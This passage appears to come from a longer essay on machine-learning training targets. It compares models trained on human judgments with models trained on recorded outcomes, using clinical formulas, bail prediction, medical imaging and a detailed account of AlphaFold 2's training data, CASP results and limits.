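| Formula copying the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate of the 29 copying formulas | 0.43 |
| Simple formula based on diagnoses (three scores added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |
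| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The copying formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86%. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, they were again more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, the figure was 72%. The margins were small, averaging 0.03.

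The reason is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a weighted sum also discards any real insight that depends on combinations of scores. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgment separates the two effects:

r_person = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

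r_formula = G × R_e

R_e, the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum, was 0.46. R_s, the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the formula that copies them, averaged 0.77. G, which measures how closely the copying formula agrees with the best one, averaged 0.68. C measures whether the part of the ratings that the copying formula does not explain is related to the part of the diagnoses that the best formula does not explain. It averaged 0.08, so the psychologists had a little insight beyond any weighted sum.

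With these values, the copying formula scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist scores lower because inconsistency takes about 0.07 off that figure and the extra insight adds back only about 0.05.

The second equation shows that a formula copying a psychologist reaches only a fraction G of the best weighted sum's accuracy. More ratings from the same psychologist would not raise G, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised it only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each had weighted the scores wrongly in a different way, averaging should have helped much more, so most of the shortfall was shared error. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a simulation of judges will retain any misconceptions the judges share. Fitting the weights to the diagnoses instead removes the problem, since G is then 1 by definition.

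Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments worked slightly better than using a formula that copied their average. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual noise, as voting does in the chess networks, so the formula had little noise left to remove and lost some of the psychologists' insight.

The diagnoses in this study were also human judgments, so the best formula still imitated people. It imitated those who diagnosed the patients rather than psychologists who saw only 11 scores. It also had an advantage in the test, because the diagnoses it was derived from served as the correct answers. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that avoids this problem. People learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and color by a rule the experimenters had set. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct values, and a weighted sum fitted to those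 answers had a correlation of 0.89, even though the true rule was not a weighted sum.

### Predicting the defendant instead of the judge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions, in which a judge releases a defendant until trial or keeps them in jail. Their data included about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model's inputs were facts from the file, such as the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. Its main target was whether a released defendant later failed to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for this outcome and ran separate checks on rearrests.

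In bail decisions, judges predict what defendants will do. A missed court date is the outcome they are trying to predict, even though it is also human behavior. A court clerk records it whether or not the judge expected it, so the limits of judges' skill have no obvious way to affect the record, except through the choice of whom to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the model to rank defendants by risk, then simulated a policy of jailing those ranked highest. If the policy jailed as many people as the judges did, it reduced crime, measured as failures to appear, by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping crime at the judges' level. The judges made their largest errors with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of those the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

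Judges may also have been trying to prevent violence or treat racial groups equally, so a model that predicts missed court dates better than they do could make worse decisions by their standards. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their simulated policy could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results make it harder to attribute the gap to the judges' other aims, though judges may care about things that court databases don't record.

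### Outcomes that exist only for some defendants

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the records contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It affects both training a model and testing whether the model is better than the judges.

Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files, but 50 of them have a relative in the courtroom who will try to make sure they return. If released, 10% of those 50 would miss their court date, compared with 60% of the other 50. A judge who notices the relatives releases only the first group, so the records show a 10% rate of missed court dates for young defendants with such files. A model trained on those records would recommend releasing all 100, and 35% would miss court. The records are accurate, but they are a biased sample because the judge chose whom to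 release using information that isn't in the files.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar groups of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar 1,000 releases 800, and 125 miss court. The researchers can use the model to select 100 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to jail. If 40 of those 100 had missed court, only 110 of the remaining 800 did. The model would then do better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

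Comparing judges can show what happens when a model jails more people than a lenient judge does, but not what happens when it releases someone whom even lenient judges jail. The main figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a broader simulation, which also requires estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues based those estimates on released defendants with similar files and examined how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggested. The comparison between judges is firmer evidence that the model predicts better, while the exact size of the gains depends more on assumptions.

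The method works only because judges disagree. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) develops this into a general model, with the screening of job applicants as its example. When recruiters are inconsistent, their individual decisions are less accurate, but some applicants they would usually reject get through, and those applicants' results show whether the usual rejection was a mistake. An algorithm can use these results to correct the recruiters' bias. If the recruiters all apply the same bias consistently, the records contain no such cases, and the algorithm will preserve the bias or make it worse.

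### A model of the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the same files, so their study comes close to a controlled comparison of targets. A policy that followed this model's predictions did better than the judges, even though the judges could see the defendant and hear the lawyers. The model trained on defendants' conduct did better than both.

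Goldberg's formulas show the same order. The success of the predicted judge suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they added more noise than useful information on average, though they may sometimes have been responding to something important in the courtroom.

Later work supports the view that some of the judges' errors are systematic. According to a 2024 report in the Jerusalem Post, Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, studied such errors and found that replacing some judicial decisions with algorithms could improve outcomes.

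Training a formula on outcomes does not always give it a large advantage over people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people on an online work platform to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. In that paper, a repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases. The algorithms' advantage was greater when people did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's position. A short description may also contain too little information for any method to predict much better than a careful person without training.

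### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The grades explain patients' pain poorly. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays are in severe pain. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some physical causes.

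To distinguish between these explanations, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict pain directly from X-rays. They used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients who had arthritis or a high risk of it. Each patient's answers to a survey about pain during activities such as straightening the knee gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network on data from 2,877 of the patients and tested it on data from the other 1,295.

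The pain score is a recorded observation here, although a person supplied it. A radiologist's grade is a judgment about the X-ray, and a model that learns to predict it learns how radiologists read X-rays. The patients reported what they felt, without interpreting their X-rays, so their answers measured one effect of the knee's condition. The cake eater's report in Silver and Sutton's example is the same kind of data. Pain reports still contain measurement error, because people use the scale differently and a bad week can change an answer.

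The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the radiologists' grades only 10%. The network had a much larger advantage in explaining differences in pain between groups of patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse than other patients' by 10.6 points on average. Comparing patients with the same radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for 32% of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes, twice as much as the grades did.

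Radiologists assign their grades to describe damage, not to predict pain, so the test favored the network. Pierson and colleagues made the comparison fairer by converting each grade into the pain score that best matched it. They also divided the network's predictions into five levels, to check that its advantage did not come only from a finer scale. The network was still more accurate. Besides pain, the researchers trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, to guide it toward medically useful features. Human labels can therefore help a model learn without limiting it to their accuracy, provided that the main target comes from elsewhere.

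The network was also limited by which patients its training data covered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size reduced it an average of 4.9 times as much.

The central inference, according to slides on the study published by the US National Academies, is that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, then the pain is in the knee. But a network can also use clues in an image that are unrelated to the cause. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper on the language of AI, describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, though nobody thinks the cause of that preference is in the knee. X-rays may reveal a patient's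 background or which clinic took the image, and these can be associated with diet.

Pierson and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. Their network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, and they found no sign that it relied on features specific to one clinic. It also helped identify patients whose pain would later be severe, even after the researchers took current pain into account. These checks make the refried-beans explanation less likely but do not rule it out, because the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

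Human labels remain common partly because they are easy to obtain. According to the National Academies' slides, hospitals routinely store X-rays with the radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays with the patient's own account of the pain are much harder to find. The knee study depended on a publicly funded project that had followed patients for years and asked them about their pain.

### Traits that doctors do not read from the retina

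The radiologists had a grade that could be compared with the network's predictions, but for some targets no useful human labels exist. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Eye doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but they did not know how to read a patient's age, sex or smoking habits from them. The researchers took these labels from clinical records and health surveys instead. They tested the networks on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from American clinics.

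| What the network predicted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Age | average error 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index | average error 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sex | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Major heart or circulatory event within five years | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The results are for the British patients. In the first three rows, the comparison is the error from guessing the group's average for everyone. The other rows show the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. In the last row, the comparison is SCORE, a European risk calculator based on standard medical information.

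If the researchers had trained the network on eye doctors' guesses of each patient's sex, the targets would have been little better than chance. The network could not have reached 0.97 by averaging them, because averaging recovers only information that the guesses contain. Training on each patient's recorded sex let the network use information that was already in the photographs.

A recorded target does not guarantee a good prediction, as the network's weaker results show. Its predictions of body mass index were barely better than guessing the average for every patient. Predicted blood pressure rose with actual blood pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then leveled off, so the network underestimated the highest readings. For heart and circulatory events, it had only 631 cases for training and testing. A model that used only age reached an AUC of 0.66, so much of the network's 0.70 may have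 come from its ability to estimate age. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) lists several later studies, including one on how age and sex influence the other predictions.

### Heart and cancer models of 2025 and 2026

Recent medical models often take their targets from a better test than the one they receive as input. EchoNext, which Timothy Poterucha and colleagues presented in 2025, reads electrocardiograms, which are cheap, common recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its targets come from echocardiograms, ultrasound scans that show the heart's chambers and valves. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, a 2026 study that tested a smaller version on other patients, reports that the original trained on more than a million pairs of recordings and scans from over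 230,000 patients at eight hospitals. The original model detected structural heart disease with an AUC of 0.852 and outperformed cardiologists at the same diagnosis.

Damaged valves can strain the heart and change its electrical signals, but cardiologists detect only some of these changes. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a 2025 review, describes the patterns that models learn from electrocardiograms as "imperceptible to human readers". The training targets come from echocardiograms, which people usually interpret, so they are partly human judgments. But echocardiograms show the valves moving, which gives those people much more information than an electrocardiogram would. Their errors still limit the model, but the limit is set by how accurately people read echocardiograms rather than electrocardiograms. Stockfish's searches similarly supplied the targets for the chess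 network that learned to judge positions without searching.

In cancer research, a later diagnosis can be a better label for a scan than the doctor's reading at the time. When doctors diagnose pancreatic cancer in a patient who was scanned for another reason months or years earlier, researchers can label the old scan with that diagnosis. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer*, a 2025 review, describes a 2022 model trained this way. It correctly identified 95% of the scans from people later diagnosed and 90% of those from a comparison group, and it distinguished the two groups better than two radiologists did. A model trained on the doctors' original reports would mostly have learned to call the pre-diagnosis scans normal. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to scans taken up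 to a decade before diagnosis, using features of the main pancreatic duct.

A model trained on doctors' labels could also become better than any one doctor if the doctors specialize. In Cunningham's example, a tumor detector learns from several radiologists, each labeling only the kind of scan they know best. The detector would still miss any early tumor that the relevant specialist had labeled as healthy tissue.

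### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Critics of outcome-based prediction object that an outcome may be a poor stand-in for what people want to know. Rearrest is the usual example. Courts want to know whether a released defendant will commit a crime, but the records only show whether the police made an arrest. Suppose that 20% of defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime. If the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second, the recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate defendants from the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous, even though both groups are equally dangerous.

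Arrest records have a systematic error, like readings from a thermometer on a sunny wall, and the error comes from human choices about where to send the police. This is a serious objection to using models trained on these records in court. It also narrows the contrast between human judgments and recorded outcomes, because people's biases can affect what they do before anyone records it.

The objection is weaker for missed court dates, because the court knows who was absent. But a defendant may miss court because a bus broke down or they misunderstood a letter, and a text-message reminder might help more than jail. A judge cannot determine from an accurate prediction of absence which response would be fair or effective.

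Electrocardiogram models have predicted ultrasound results, their recorded target, better than cardiologists, but it is unclear whether they achieve the real aim of helping patients live longer. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the models helped doctors find more heart disease early. In randomized trials in ordinary care, however, they did not reduce deaths or hospital admissions for heart failure, and patients were no more likely to start the recommended drugs. The review calls for larger and longer trials, which might still find a benefit.

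The knee study similarly leaves open whether surgery would help the patients its network identifies. Pierson and colleagues calculated that using the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. Patients with severe pain and visible causes in the knee are plausible candidates, but the network was trained to predict pain, and its training data did not include how patients who never had surgery would have fared with it.

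## AlphaFold: learning from measured protein structures

In protein structure prediction, the training target is the measured shape of the molecule. This is much closer to the real aim than the recorded outcomes in the medical studies, which were often stand-ins for what doctors wanted to know.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly influences what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen in the blood. According to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), reading a protein's amino-acid sequence costs cents or less, while finding its shape routinely takes months of laboratory work. Scientists had tried for about half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins.

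AlphaFold 2 learned from an archive of measured protein structures, without using self-play or running experiments. David Silver, who co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper, later wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience" with Sutton.

### Where the targets came from

The archive is the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that experimenters have worked out since the 1970s. Most come from X-ray crystallography. Experimenters purify a protein, grow a crystal of it, record how the crystal scatters X-rays, and calculate a map of where the electrons are. They fit a model of the atoms into this map. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the molecules and combine many microscope images of them. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they measure how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields and use the responses to determine how far apart certain atoms are.

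Each entry lists the positions of the protein's atoms. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins were known, compared with billions of known sequences. They trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

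### How related sequences reveal contacts

Before the network runs, ordinary search programs look for related proteins, usually versions of the same protein in other species. One database they search contains 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up the results in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, in which each row is a protein and each column is a position in the chain.

Mutations that occur together in this table are clues to the protein's shape. The invented example below shows three positions that are far apart in the chain.

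| | Position 12 | Position 40 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein of interest | positive charge | small | negative charge |
| Relative 1 | positive charge | large | negative charge |
| Relative 2 | negative charge | small | positive charge |
| Relative 3 | negative charge | large | positive charge |

Whenever the charge at position 12 changes, the charge at position 57 changes too, so the two always attract each other. This is probably because they touch in the folded protein. If both were positive, they would repel each other and the protein might not fold properly, so organisms with that combination would tend to die out. Position 40 varies independently, so there is no evidence that it touches either. Four sequences would be far too few to rule out coincidence, so the search needs large databases.

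Researchers knew that sequence records held this clue long before they had methods that could extract it well. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the test that made AlphaFold 2 famous, dates the proposal to 1994. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the most confident predictions of distant contacts were right, even though the supply of sequences grew enormously. Better statistical methods raised the figure to almost 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70% in 2018.

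AlphaFold 2 can also receive the measured structures of a few related proteins, called templates. They help little unless the alignment is very small.

### From the alignment to a structure

The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables at once. One is the alignment, and the other stores the network's current information about how each pair of amino acids in the protein is related in space. Over 48 rounds, the network uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, and the pair table affects how it processes the alignment.

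The pair table has to describe a structure that could exist. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. The designers chose this way of combining information, but the network learns the distances from data.

The second main part, the structure module, converts the tables into positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a location and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. At first it ignores the chemical bonds between neighbors in the chain, so that it can move one piece without moving the rest. The network then feeds its result back through both parts to refine it.

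Jumper and colleagues reconstructed the network's predicted structure after every round to see how it took shape. In an easy case, the right structure appeared within the first few rounds. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly all the rounds to reach a good one.

During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the structure in the Protein Data Bank. The main loss compares the two from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. In simplified form it is

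loss = average over all k and i of min(c, |p_ik − m_ik|)

Here p_ik is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, m_ik is the measured position of that atom from the same viewpoint, and c caps how much any one error can count.

Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network predicts each half perfectly but gets the angle of the hinge wrong. From the viewpoint of any amino acid, the atoms in its own half are in the right place and those in the other half are wrong. Half of the terms in the average are therefore zero, and training can correct the hinge without disturbing what is already right. Laying the whole prediction over the measured structure once would spread the error across both halves. The viewpoints also distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which the distances between atoms alone cannot do.

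The network also learns to fill in amino acids that the researchers have hidden in the alignment, which teaches it how related sequences vary. It also estimates its own accuracy at each position on a scale from 0 to 100, and training compares this estimate with the actual accuracy. None of these training targets is an expert's opinion of how a sequence will fold.

### Training on its own predictions

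AlphaFold 2 had a further round of training, called self-distillation, that looks a little like self-play. An initial version, trained on measured structures, predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences whose structures nobody had measured. The researchers kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank.

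In self-play, the rules of the game decide who wins, so the results can show that a move the program favored was bad. Self-distillation has no such check, so if the first network confidently predicted a wrong shape, the second network learned it. No experiment corrected the error, and the second network did not select what to try next.

The additional information came from the sequences, which are also records of nature. The second network received only part of each alignment, so in effect it learned to predict the first network's structures from less evidence. The measured structures in the mixture kept the training tied to experiments, much as real data kept models from degrading in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work on synthetic data.

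Jumper and colleagues tested each component's contribution by removing it and retraining the network. Self-distillation, which trains the network on its own predictions, improved accuracy considerably, but the network could also reach high accuracy using only structures from the Protein Data Bank. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence from an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2. It reports accuracy as lDDT, a score with a maximum of 1 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted and measured structures. A network trained briefly on 10,000 measured protein chains, without self-distillation, scored above 0.81. With the full training data and longer training, the score peaked at 0.83. Most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy therefore came from the experimentally measured structures.

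### The blind test of 2020

Every two years since 1994, an experiment called CASP has tested predictions of protein structures that experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Participants receive only the proteins' sequences, so they cannot adjust their methods to fit the answers. Ninety-seven research groups from 19 countries took part in the 14th round, in 2020.

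CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of its measured position. The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 70%, 90%, 96% and 100%, the score is 89. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Because the experiments also have errors, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical limit at about 90 and consider predictions above it competitive with experiment.

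AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and about two thirds of its predictions passed 90. Another group scored higher on only four targets. Jumper and colleagues also report a clear gap in median error, calculated without the worst 5% of each structure.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error across all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

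In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University researcher who develops competing methods, described some of the largest differences between AlphaFold 2 and the next best method. On some proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next best method scored about 20, which AlQuraishi called nonsense.

At CASP14, AlphaFold competed against other computer methods and the expert groups that ran them, since nobody predicts protein structures by hand. In the "human" category, experts could use any software, study the literature and correct the results. DeepMind entered this category too, and its staff intervened in a few predictions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, calculated that the main interventions raised the average score by 1.14 points over the automated system in use at the time, but by only 0.01 points over the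 improved system they had by the end of the competition. Human corrections therefore contributed very little to the result.

A related exercise shows what could have gone wrong if AlphaFold 2 had been trained on experts' predictions. During the pandemic, CASP's participants predicted structures for ten coronavirus proteins and used dozens of methods to estimate which predictions were best. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one estimation method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Some of the methods favored predictions that resembled the others, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think AlphaFold's were too far from the consensus for these methods to identify as the best. As in chess, choosing by consensus fails when most of the sources are wrong. AlphaFold 2 avoided this problem because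 it had learned from measured structures.

The result also contradicted experts' assumption that learning from data would never reach atomic accuracy without detailed simulation of the forces between atoms. CASP had added a separate category for refining predictions in 2008 because of this assumption, but none of the refined predictions in 2020 came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

### Predictions compared with measurements

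AlphaFold learned from imperfect measurements, yet its predictions were more accurate than some structures determined by NMR. Jumper and colleagues describe two CASP targets for which a later analysis found that AlphaFold's prediction fitted the NMR data better than the experimenters' own model. After other researchers reanalyzed the data for one of these targets, the new structure scored 89 when compared with AlphaFold's prediction. Nielsen cites a larger study by Nicholas Fowler and Mike Williamson, who compared predictions with NMR structures of 904 human proteins and found that the predictions were usually more accurate.

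This is possible because errors that differ from one experiment to the next tend to average out in training. AlphaFold 2 also learned mainly from crystal structures, which are often more precise than NMR structures.

AlphaFold's predictions matched good crystal data less closely than structures determined by experiment did. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions with electron maps calculated from X-ray measurements. The researchers made the maps without using the structures that the original experimenters had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, so the maps were not biased toward those structures. The deposited structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, and AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56. Some of the difference came from slight bending across whole proteins,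 but correcting for it raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far the predicted positions were from the deposited ones. The last row of the table shows how much two crystal structures of the same protein differ when the molecules are packed differently.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median difference | Positions more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
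| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is a useful guide, but even among the positions predicted with the most confidence, one in ten was off by more than the width of an atom. About 20% of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, pointed a different way from the deposited structure, and at least 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were just as common in the amino acids that the original experimenters had discussed as important to the protein's function, so they could mislead a drug designer who needs to know exactly how a molecule fits into a protein.

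These findings qualify CASP's description of the predictions as competitive with experiment. A score above 90 means that the predicted backbone differs from the measured structure by about as much as experimental error would explain, but the score does not measure the accuracy of every side chain. AlphaFold 2's predictions are usually less accurate than a good measurement of a protein, though they can be more accurate than a poor one.

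Some errors in the archive do not average out. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which may differ from the protein's usual shape in a living cell. All crystals restrict molecules' movement, and the 2025 review *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold sometimes predicts too much rigidity because crystal structures dominate the archive. By contrast, the distortions caused by neighboring molecules vary between crystals, so the network had no consistent pattern to learn. Where such a distortion had pushed part of a protein out of place, CASP's assessors thought the predictions were probably closer to the natural shape than the measurements were.

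### Proteins unlike those in the archive

AlphaFold 2's other main limit is coverage. It becomes much less accurate when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, though having more than about 100 adds little. It is also weak on proteins whose shape comes mainly from contact with different proteins, because it receives only one chain. Terwilliger and colleagues note that only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins have a confidence score above 90, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the low-scoring amino acids are probably in regions with no fixed shape, so experiments might not reveal a structure there either.

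Ahdritz and colleagues tested the effect of coverage directly by retraining their copy of AlphaFold 2 on selected parts of the archive. Training on only 1,000 randomly chosen chains, less than 1% of the total, gave an accuracy score of 0.64, compared with a median of 0.62 for the first AlphaFold, which had led the field in 2018. Removing whole families of shapes reduced accuracy more. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the families did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains, so more examples of familiar shapes did not fully make up for the missing ones.

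Still, the network could predict shapes well beyond those it had learned from. Most proteins contain coils called helices, flat sheets, or both. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins that combine the two. The helix network placed sheets in roughly the right region but got their atomic details wrong. Kryshtafovych and colleagues likewise reject the idea that AlphaFold 2 only matches new proteins to stored ones, because there are astronomically more possible arrangements of atoms than the archive contains.

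Proteins that can switch between two different folds are a harder test. AlphaFold 2 had predicted both folds of some of these proteins, but it may have memorized them rather than learned general rules of folding. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) reports that both folds of every protein in its test set were in the training data of the open-source copy, and so were probably in AlphaFold 2's as well. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, then tested a version of the network trained on fewer structures on eight fold-switching proteins. They attributed AlphaFold 2's earlier successes to its training set. For unusual proteins like these, a correct prediction may show only that an experimenter had already measured the structure.

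### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, predicts the shapes of complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its designers removed some of the specialized parts of AlphaFold 2 and added many predictions from earlier versions to the training data, but gave measured structures more weight. The developers reported that its predictions were sometimes physically unacceptable because they contained overlapping atoms or a mirror image of the correct chemical group.

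In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and similar models had learned why a small molecule binds to a protein. They replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule in its pocket with others that could not, and in some tests the replacements were bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models often still put the molecule there. This suggests that the models had learned where such molecules usually sit in similar proteins, but had not reliably learned the forces that keep them there.

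Peter Škrinjar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing such models on complexes published after the training cutoff. The models were much less accurate when a complex did not resemble any in the training set. A coverage limit is the most natural explanation, because the archive contains far fewer examples of each kind of drug binding than of common protein folds. This inaccuracy is a serious weakness in drug discovery, where the most valuable molecules may be unlike anything in the archive.

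In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls predicting protein structure major progress and names designing proteins with chosen properties as the next step. He also hopes for models of whole pathways and structures within cells, which are too complex for one person to understand.

### Whether the archive is human data

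One could object that the Protein Data Bank is as much a human product as a collection of chess games, because people chose which proteins to study and fitted the atomic models. Nielsen emphasizes that an "experimental" structure depends heavily on theory. An X-ray detector does not capture all the information needed to calculate the electron density map, so crystallographers often begin with a guess, typically the structure of a related protein, and check whether it accounts for the data.

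These human choices affect AlphaFold 2, because the choice of proteins determines which shapes the archive covers and mistakes in fitting add measurement error. But neither limits the network to people's ability to predict a shape from a sequence. The crystallographer used X-ray data to work out the structure, and the network has to predict the same structure without that data, just as the heart model had to work without the ultrasound scans.

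The X-ray data also restrict what a crystallographer can claim. If someone puts a side chain where the map shows no electrons, other researchers can see the mismatch. The record of a chess game contains no comparable check on a player's moves. Terwilliger and colleagues calculated maps separately, and the deposited structures agree closely with them. This is good evidence that the measurements determined the training targets more than the experimenters' expectations did.

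A newer, stronger version of the objection is that AlphaFold's mistakes could enter the archive and later networks could learn them. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, crystallographers now often use AlphaFold's predictions as their starting guess, and both major software packages for the work can import them. Errors could spread this way if the starting guess influences the final structure. Reassuringly, Terwilliger and colleagues also started from AlphaFold predictions when they calculated their maps, and the maps still exposed errors in those predictions. The danger is greater when the experimental data are poor, because the final structure then depends more on the guess.

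Silver and Sutton recommend that a learning system generate its own experience, but AlphaFold 2 surpassed every rival method without doing so. The knowledge it drew on did come from trial and error outside the computer. Natural selection tested mutations over billions of years, and the alignments record which ones survived. Experimenters then spent decades testing ways to purify and crystallize proteins. AlphaFold 2 is therefore no evidence that science can do without experiments.

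### Whether other fields could do the same

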